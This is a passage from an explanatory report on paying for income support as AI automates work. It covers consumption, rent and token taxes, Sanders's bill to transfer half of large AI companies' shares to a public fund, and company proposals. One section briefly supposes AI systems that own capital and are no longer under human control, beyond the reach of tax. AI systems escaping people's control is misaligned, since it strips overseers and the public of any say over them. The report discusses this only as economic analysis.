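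The true rate would be higher. About a sixth of GDP goes to replacing worn-out buildings and machines, and governments normally let companies deduct this cost. Deducting it halves the amount the government can tax and doubles the rate to about 77%, on top of the taxes that owners of capital already pay. The formula also assumes that people would keep investing as much as before.

Automation could make the same payment much easier to afford:

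| | National income | Capital's share | Capital income | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States today | $32 trillion | one third | $10.7 trillion | 38% |
| Same size, more automated | $32 trillion | two thirds | $21.3 trillion | 19% |
| Twice the size, more automated | $64 trillion | two thirds | $42.7 trillion | 10% |

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If it kept up that pace, which would be unusual for a rich country, it would double in about sixteen years.

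However, $1,000 a month would look meagre in a country twice as rich. If the payment doubled along with average income, growth would not reduce the tax rate, which would be 19% in both of the more automated economies. Growth lowers the tax rate needed to meet what Keynes called absolute needs, but not the rate needed to keep people from falling behind their neighbours.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost counts every payment, including those that people hand straight back in tax. Suppose a country has three residents, and a 20% income tax pays each of them $12,000 a year:

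| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,000 | $12,000 | +$8,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |

The gross cost is $36,000, but only $8,000 moves from one person to another. The net figure is a better measure of how much the richest resident gives up, but a poor basis for predicting how people will behave, because all three residents now keep only 80 cents of each extra dollar they earn. They may work less, as participants did in the American negative income tax trials.

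A government could also save money by replacing existing benefits. About 70 million Americans receive Social Security, the public pension and disability scheme. If the new payment replaced the first $1,000 of their monthly benefit, the government would save up to $840 billion a year, and the 38% tax rate would fall to about 31%. But most of them would gain nothing. Finland's trial cost little extra per recipient because its payment also replaced existing benefits.

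### How much revenue comes from wages

Governments would have to find this money while automation weakened their main source of revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%. About four fifths of the income tax revenue comes from wages and retirement income. Many other rich countries rely more on value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that businesses collect at each stage of production.

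Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could raise from taxing labour, as a share of output:

maximum share = (1 − k) ÷ (1 + ε × (1 − k))

Here ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their after-tax wage. If ε is 0.5, the most a wage tax could raise is 50% of output when capital's share is a third, 29% when it is two thirds and under 10% when it is nine tenths. No government would want to reach these maximums, since the first requires a 75% tax on wages. Wages might still rise in dollars if AI made the economy grow fast enough. In the last row of the earlier table, total wages are the same as today, although they make up only a third of income.

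Sceptics think the tax base is in little danger. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, published by the think tank ITIF, Long (2026) argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology. Long starts with a labour share of 57% and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, and assumes the economy grows at its average rate since 2004. For revenue to stay below its starting level, the labour share would have to fall to 52% within a year and to about 21% within ten.

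That threshold is a low standard for a healthy tax base, because Long's growth rate includes inflation. In ten years, $4.7 trillion of revenue would buy much less than it does today. If the growth rate were instead 2% a year after inflation, the same method would give a ten-year threshold of about 39%. Revenue would also need to grow if an ageing population or displaced workers needed more support.

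Even so, a fall from 57% to 39% in ten years would be about four times as fast as the decline in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure since 2000. Long is right that the figures so far do not show a collapsing tax base, but a universal payment would require new taxes even if wages held up.

### Taxing what people buy

When machines have displaced most labour but people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing consumption and leaving productive investment untaxed. Their framework treats this separately from a situation in which AI systems themselves absorb a growing share of output.

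Their reason is that a constant-rate consumption tax taxes existing wealth without penalising saving. If there is a 25% tax on everything, a woman with $1 million in savings can buy only $800,000 worth of goods. This is equivalent to taking 20% of her savings at the start, and she cannot avoid the tax by spending sooner. A tax on investment income does penalise saving. If she invests $100 at 5% a year, she will have $432 after thirty years, but a 40% tax on each year's return would leave her with $243. She could have avoided that 44% loss by spending the $100 immediately.

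Poor people spend a larger share of their income than rich people do, so a consumption tax on its own takes a larger share of their income. A universal payment can more than make up for this. With a 25% tax and a payment of $12,000 a year, someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods a year pays $5,000 in tax and comes out $7,000 ahead. Only people who buy more than $48,000 worth a year lose money.

Consumption tax rates could be high. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes. By the same method, paying everyone $1,000 a month as well would raise the rate to about 57%, more than twice Denmark's 25% VAT. If the economy were twice as large, the payment would add about 10 percentage points instead of 19.

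High rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves. Someone with plenty of free time might cook at home if restaurant meals carried a 57% tax, even if she would rather eat out. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might then tax some goods more than others. For example, they could set higher rates on goods used in time-consuming activities, since they cannot tax the time itself.

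The transition would also be unfair to some savers. A man of 68 who had paid income tax on his wages for forty years would pay tax again when he spent his savings. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected rise in consumption tax is partly a tax on existing wealth, which is one reason it raises money so efficiently.

### Rent and normal return

The other source of revenue they recommend is economic rent. Rent is any return on an investment above the normal return, which is the least that would persuade someone to invest, given the risk.

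Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, and investors could earn 8% on something equally risky. The normal return is $8 million a year. If the centre earns $20 million a year because it has the only site beside a cheap source of power, the other $12 million is rent. The government could take half the rent and the company would still build, because the remaining $14 million is more than the normal return.

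A second company plans a data centre on an ordinary site and expects to earn exactly $8 million. A 50% tax on all profit would leave it with $4 million, so it would not build. A tax on rent would cost it nothing.

In theory, a government can tax rent alone by letting companies deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately. At a 50% rate, the second company's $100 million investment would save it $50 million in tax, so the government would in effect have paid for half the data centre. The company would keep half the profit, or $4 million, which is still an 8% return on the $50 million it spent itself. This works only if the government also shares losses, which is difficult in practice.

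Rent is also hard to recognise after the event. If nine out of ten AI companies fail, the tenth must earn a great deal to justify the risk of starting one. Taxing all of its high profit as rent would discourage people from starting the next ten. Land is an easier case, because nobody has to be paid to create it. Korinek and Lockwood also mention radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites, datasets that nobody can reproduce, and monopoly profits. They think taxes on rents can raise only limited revenue today, but could matter more as capital's share of income grows.

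### Robots, computing power and tokens

Proposals for AI taxes differ mainly in whether they fall on something people consume or on something companies use to produce. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge by the number of tokens their models process. Korinek and Lockwood assess the main proposals as follows:

| Tax on | While people consume most output | If AI systems absorb much of it |
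|---|---|---|
| AI, digital or robot services sold to households | Useful, as part of VAT or sales tax | Misses most of the economy |
| Tokens | Useful if businesses are exempt | Misses most of the economy |
| Computing hardware | A fallback, because it discourages investment | Useful |
| Robots | A fallback, for the same reason | Useful for robots that AI systems own |

The business exemption prevents double taxation. If a drug company paid tax on the tokens it used in research and patients then paid tax on the drug, the government would be taxing the same tokens twice. VAT already avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases. But the exemption is hard to apply when a freelance translator uses one AI subscription both for clients and for planning a holiday, and someone who runs a free model on her own computer buys no tokens to tax.

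In their shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing computing power, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Their advice follows from a standard 1971 result in economics against taxing the goods that businesses use in production. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company that would benefit if governments took this advice, but Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

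Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have argued that, besides raising revenue, a robot tax could steer companies towards technology that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. This works only while human labour is still valuable. A robot tax may therefore be useful early on to protect wages and much later to raise revenue, but it is least useful in between.

### Harvesting from AI systems

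Consumption taxes would raise little if most output never reached people. AI systems might run companies and reinvest nearly everything in data centres, power plants and more AI, leaving few wages or household purchases to tax. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme version in which an AI entity owns all capital and people live entirely on what the government takes from it. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

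In the basic model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4% a year. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profits. Suppose the stock grows by 20%, from $100 trillion to $120 trillion. The tax takes $4.8 trillion, or 24% of that year's growth. If the stock had grown by only 5%, the tax would take 84% of the growth.

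The 4% figure also depends on how much people value extra income once they are well off. Under another common assumption, and the same 20% growth, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is about 11%. An 11% rate would give people $13.2 trillion in the first year instead of $4.8 trillion. But the stock would grow by about 7% a year after tax instead of 15%, and after fourteen years the 4% rate would raise more each year.

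The economist Matthew Weinzierl doubts that the extreme version makes sense. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (2025), he asks why AI systems that people no longer control would let anyone tax them. The model is easier to defend if a few extremely rich people own the AI industry and have no use for more consumption. Governments could then adapt corporation tax, which now largely exempts the normal return by letting companies deduct depreciation and interest.

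### Whether to tax capital sooner

If people remain in charge, Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital. Most countries already tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits. He argues that these taxes make the economic system legitimate in people's eyes, a benefit that standard theory ignores. Voters who had lost their jobs to machines might not accept a system in which the machines' owners were taxed only on what they spent. Owners who save most of their income would also keep whatever political influence their wealth gave them, so a government that waited until it needed to tax them might no longer be able to.

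Korinek and Lockwood's own model gives this view some support. If evasion or household production limits how high consumption taxes can go, the best policy includes some tax on the normal return, even though that tax slows growth. The best rate is higher if officials cannot tell normal returns from rents. The dispute is therefore partly about how well governments can collect consumption taxes and identify rents, which varies from country to country.

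Long objects that taxing capital more would reduce investment in AI and help China overtake the United States. American semiconductor companies, for example, spend about 17.7% of their revenue on research and development. For the near future, Korinek and Lockwood mostly agree with this argument against shifting taxes from labour to capital. It is much weaker against taxes on land or household consumption.

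Weinzierl also questions the universal payment. He expects even a large basic income to give displaced workers only limited help. He would consider subsidising work instead, including tasks that people find meaningful but that earn little today. Drawing on Korinek's earlier research, Korinek and Lockwood reply that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people ignore when deciding whether to do it.

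The refugee trials in Bangladesh provide a little evidence for and against that condition. Workers were willing to continue unpaid, which suggests they knew the job was good for them, but husbands may not fully consider how much their wives gain when they have a job.

### Politicians and executives who favour payments

Elon Musk is the most prominent supporter of universal payments. In April 2026 he called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" (The Washington Times, 2026). He named no tax in the post and argued that AI and robots would produce so much that the payments would not cause inflation. At the White House on 29 September, he again described universal high income as the most likely outcome (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

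The basic income scholar Karl Widerquist writes in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* that Musk's prediction about inflation is possible but wishful thinking. Current figures support his caution. If the government paid everyone $1,000 a month with new money, it would add spending worth almost 13% of GDP in the first year, about three times the growth rate in the third quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated in August that consumer prices were already rising at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter (BEA, 2026).

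A high income would cost far more. Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, said it would bankrupt any government that tried it, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*. At $5,000 a month, it would cost $20.5 trillion a year in the United States, nearly twice all income from capital, so he is right about the present. In the larger, more automated economy, it would take a 48% tax on capital income, which is at least arithmetically possible.

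European politicians have been more tentative. The British minister Jason Stockwood called for a basic income to cushion AI job losses, according to Rogelberg's *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (2026). At the German government's digital summit in early November 2026, a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether AI would make a basic income necessary. Merz replied that he had long had reservations about the idea and saw many disadvantages in it. But he added that AI would change working life so fundamentally that "many of these aspects" would need thought in the coming years, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*.

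The newspaper's headline fairly described this as a hint of sympathy, but it is not a policy, and his party officially opposes a basic income. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has gone further. In October he was still considering the idea as a response to AI, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026). Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that Wildberger has suggested an unconditional payment could soften the disruption. The same article cites a much milder forecast by Andrea Nahles, who heads the federal employment agency. She expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 German jobs over fifteen years and perhaps to create as many new ones. If she is right, Germany will need to help workers change jobs long before it has to support a population without work.

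Sam Altman helped to fund the OpenResearch trial, but he now favours a different approach. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said that he used to be excited about basic income but would now prefer everyone to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". A government that owned part of the AI industry could pay people from its share of the profits and would need to raise less in tax.

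## Public ownership of AI companies and national wealth funds

The ownership share that Altman now prefers to a basic income would probably take the form of a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns finance public spending or payments to citizens. Most of the large existing funds grew out of oil. A country can sell a barrel only once, but if it invests the proceeds and spends no more than the return, the income can last indefinitely:

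next year's fund = this year's fund × (1 + return − payout)

A fund that earns 4% a year above inflation and pays out 4% keeps its purchasing power. If it pays out 5%, it loses about a quarter of its real value in thirty years.

### How Alaska and Norway spend their oil money

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties go into the fund's principal, which politicians cannot spend without another amendment. They can spend the earnings, but state law now limits annual withdrawals to 5% of the fund's average value over five years.

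Alaska's Permanent Fund holds over $89 billion, according to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill from June 2026. Five per cent of that is about $6,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was only $1,000. Most of the rest pays for public services, in a state with no income tax. Legislators decide the split every year, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. The dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023.

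Norway's government collects most of the profit from the country's oil and gas through a 78% tax rate and its own stakes in the fields, and puts the money in a fund that invests only abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, puts the fund at more than $2 trillion. Under a guideline that dates from 2001, the government may spend the fund's expected real return, now set at 3%, which is about $60 billion a year, or nearly $11,000 per Norwegian. It spends the money through its ordinary budget and doesn't send cheques to citizens.

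Parliament can exceed the guideline, and did so during the pandemic. Norwegians also argue about what the fund should own. In November 2025 parliament suspended the fund's ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because ministers feared the fund would have to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

### Half of every large AI company

Oil states usually own their oil, but the US government does not own the AI industry, so it would have to buy shares in AI companies, accept them as gifts or take them. Sanders proposed taking them in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026.

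The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing hardware for AI, advanced robots or large AI models. Each would have to give the Treasury enough new shares, for no payment, to make up half of the total. A company with 100 shares, for example, would issue another 100. This would halve every existing owner's stake, including those of American pension funds and Norway's fund. The company would also have to match any shares it issued later with new shares for the Treasury, so the transfer is not quite the "one-time" tax Sanders describes. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them, so Amazon would presumably have to split its data centres from its shops.

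A seven-member commission would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists provided by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would vote the government's shares and choose directors, with a duty to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. High returns are not among these goals, and the directors could pursue the goals even against the company's financial interests.

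The fund could pay out 5% of its average value each year, for direct payments to Americans and for services such as healthcare and housing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, this would initially provide more than $1,000 a year for each person. The arithmetic is correct, provided that all the money goes into direct payments:

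| | Value of the fund | 5% a year | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,023 a year |
| Fund needed for $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 a year |

An $82 trillion fund would be worth more than two and a half times the country's yearly output. At Norway's 3% payout rate, the fund would have to reach $137 trillion to pay out the same amount. Sanders's fund would take about 26 years to reach $82 trillion even if it grew by an exceptional 10% a year after inflation and payouts.

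Even the $350 billion might be hard to collect in cash. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to pay people, and fast-growing companies often pay small dividends or none. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. That is more than the roughly $600 billion of AI investment expected in the United States in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The commission could sell some shares instead, but the public would then own less than half.

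### Objections to the bill

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, but it does not analyse their chances. They would probably argue that the government was taking private property without compensation, or that the transfer was a tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax on AI activity, perhaps to avoid the second argument.

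Investors have a more practical complaint, that the $200 million threshold and the matching rule would discourage companies from growing. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the threshold probably reaches well beyond the leading companies. A start-up approaching it would have a strong reason to stay small. The matching rule would discourage larger companies from raising money. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and private owners hold half. It sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre and gives the fund the same number free. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is worth $110 billion, but the original private owners' stake has fallen from $50 billion to $45 billion. They would gain only if the data centre were worth more than twice its cost. Companies could borrow or reinvest profits instead, although young ones often have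 no profits. The tax on rent that Korinek and Lockwood recommend would avoid this problem.

Sanders replies that the public has already contributed. AI companies trained their models on books, code, songs and conversations, mostly without asking or paying, and he thinks the people who produced them deserve a share. That argument supports giving the public something, but not specifically half, and it doesn't make investors more willing to fund the next data centre. Companies could not easily avoid the bill by moving their headquarters abroad, because it would still treat them as American if their managers and much of their business stayed.

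The fund would also hold only AI companies, whereas Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies of every kind. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com bubble, which both ended in crashes. If share prices fell, families who relied on the payments would lose income. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses and the government would not, and the government would lose no purchase money, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. Payments would fall quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over only twelve months. If share prices halved and stayed there, payments would halve within about a year, while Alaska's five-year average would spread the fall over several years.

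One advantage of concentrating the fund in AI shares is that it would pay most when people needed it most. If AI disappoints, the shares will fall, but most people will still have wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares may be worth far more. This works only if AI companies keep much of the value they create. Competition could push down the price of AI until most of the gain went to its users, as Nordhaus found for earlier innovations. Workers could then lose their jobs to AI while the fund's shares paid little.

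Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain control of the companies and a motive never to let them fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still rescue a company with other money. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, respond to critics by pointing to the civic benefits of government stakes. Public directors could, for example, delay a dangerous model that private owners wanted to release. However, Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and also to receive a dividend that depends on AI companies' share prices, and voters who had come to rely on the dividend might be less willing to slow AI down.

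Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress, but found some support for the general idea in both parties and in the industry.

### What the companies and the White House propose

OpenAI first suggested a public wealth fund in its April 2026 policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to the Free Press Journal, the fund could hold diversified, long-term investments in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. This design would spread risk better than Sanders's, but OpenAI did not commit to a size.

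By July OpenAI was in talks to give the government 5% of its shares, with other leading AI companies perhaps doing the same. At the valuation investors gave OpenAI in March, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each American about $6 annually.

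OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and giving away 5% of the company might be a cheap way to discourage Congress from taking 50%. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government that owns part of a company has a reason to help it with all three.

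Anthropic's main ownership proposal is individual capital accounts. American children born from 2025 to 2028 already qualify for a $1,000 government deposit in an investment account. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends making such accounts permanent and gradually extending them to all working-age adults, starting with young people and workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Governments could fund the accounts partly with shares in AI companies, and people could withdraw money to retrain or move house.

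Accounts grow slowly, as Anthropic acknowledges. At 5% a year above inflation, a $1,000 deposit at birth is worth about $2,400 at 18. Drawing $1,000 a month at a 5% annual payout requires a balance of $240,000, so the deposit at birth would have to be about $100,000. An account opened this year would also do little for a 45-year-old translator who loses her job next year.

Anthropic mentions wealth funds only as one possible policy if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that case. Sanders's bill nevertheless lists the company among the supporters of an AI wealth fund. The idea comes from an earlier Anthropic collection of policy ideas that the company said were not necessarily its own positions. The bill also cites Musk, whose call for a universal high income did not mention a fund.

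*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, governments could fund a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. It also mentions universal capital accounts. Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share, but it has a financial interest in how it pays. Taxes on future profits would probably cost its owners less than losing half their shares now, and would leave them in control.

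A windfall clause is a company's promise to pay out part of its profits if they become enormous, made before it knows whether they will. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. In their illustrative schedule, a company pays 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would pay about $170 billion, or about $20 for each person on Earth.

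Such a promise costs a company little at first, because profits on that scale are unlikely. Companies are therefore more willing to sign, but they have a strong reason to get out of the promise if the profits arrive. OpenAI's history suggests such promises may not last. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit kept a stake of about a quarter.

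The Trump administration has supported public stakes without publishing a plan. In June Trump called the idea a "partnership" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He later said that if AI companies gave something back, "the public will become very rich", and predicted that this would make AI popular (Fortune, 2026). The government had already paid $8.9 billion for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. But income from its existing stakes goes back to the government with no set purpose (Fortune, 2026), so a stake in OpenAI would not by itself pay anyone a dividend. The White House is also interested in influencing the companies. It had recently asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of a new model, and as a shareholder it would profit from launches that it had the power to delay.

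### Payments to people who cannot strike

Workers can defend their incomes partly because other people need their work. Train drivers can stop the trains, and a government that ruins its workers loses the taxes they pay. If machines did nearly all paid work, people living on payments from a wealth fund could not threaten to strike. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for labour and taxes, and might serve them less well if that dependence ended.

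Governments would not necessarily stop paying at once. Saudi Arabia soon restored the bonuses it had cut, although the government hardly depended on its citizens' taxes or votes. Rulers may fear unrest even when they don't need workers. But that fear is a poor guarantee of continued payments, especially if machines also take over policing.

Votes offer more protection. Two years after Alaska's governor cut the dividend, Mike Dunleavy won the office on a promise to raise it. Legislators still paid less than the old formula would have given in most years, because they needed the money for public services. Voters could punish a cut but could not guarantee a particular payment, and they wanted different things. A majority could also vote to exclude a minority, such as recent immigrants.

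A constitutional rule can stop a single budget from cutting the payment, but only if it protects the payment itself as well as the fund. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, and the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that legislators must approve the dividend each year. Sanders's bill has the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve each payout. A stronger constitutional rule would set the payout formula and require a referendum to change it, though it would still depend on officials obeying the courts.

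Individual ownership makes cuts more visible, since a government would have to take shares out of people's accounts instead of passing a smaller budget. Owners could also save for their children or move their money elsewhere. But some would sell their shares in a bad year and have nothing left. A later Congress could also reduce citizens' accounts by the method in Sanders's bill, which would halve the stakes of every shareholder in the AI industry within months.

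These protections are easier to win while people still have jobs, because workers can strike and the state needs their taxes. That is a reason to settle who owns the fund and how it pays out long before anyone could live on its payments.

### Countries with no AI companies of their own

Sanders argues that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay only people in the United States. A Nigerian novelist or a Polish programmer whose work helped train the models would get nothing and could not vote for a share.

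Governments of countries without an AI company comparable to OpenAI can buy shares in foreign companies. Norway does this, so its citizens already own part of many American technology companies. Buying enough shares to provide a meaningful income requires large savings. At a 5% payout, a fund needs $20,000 per person to provide each person with $1,000 a year. In a country where average income is $2,000, that equals ten years of the country's entire output.

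Britain launched a £500 million fund for AI companies in 2026, mainly to support start-ups and reduce dependence on foreign AI. If it paid out 5% of its value each year, each Briton would get about 36 pence a year. Even if the investments grew a hundredfold, the payment would be about £36.

Poorer countries could raise money without owning AI companies by taxing AI services when their residents buy them, or by charging for the land, minerals and electricity that data centres need. However, a country with little bargaining power might struggle to collect from a foreign supplier. Poorer countries could also receive windfall payments if a company kept its promise to make them and there were a way to deliver the money. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52% of the world's population has any form of social protection, which means many governments would first have to build a way to pay people.
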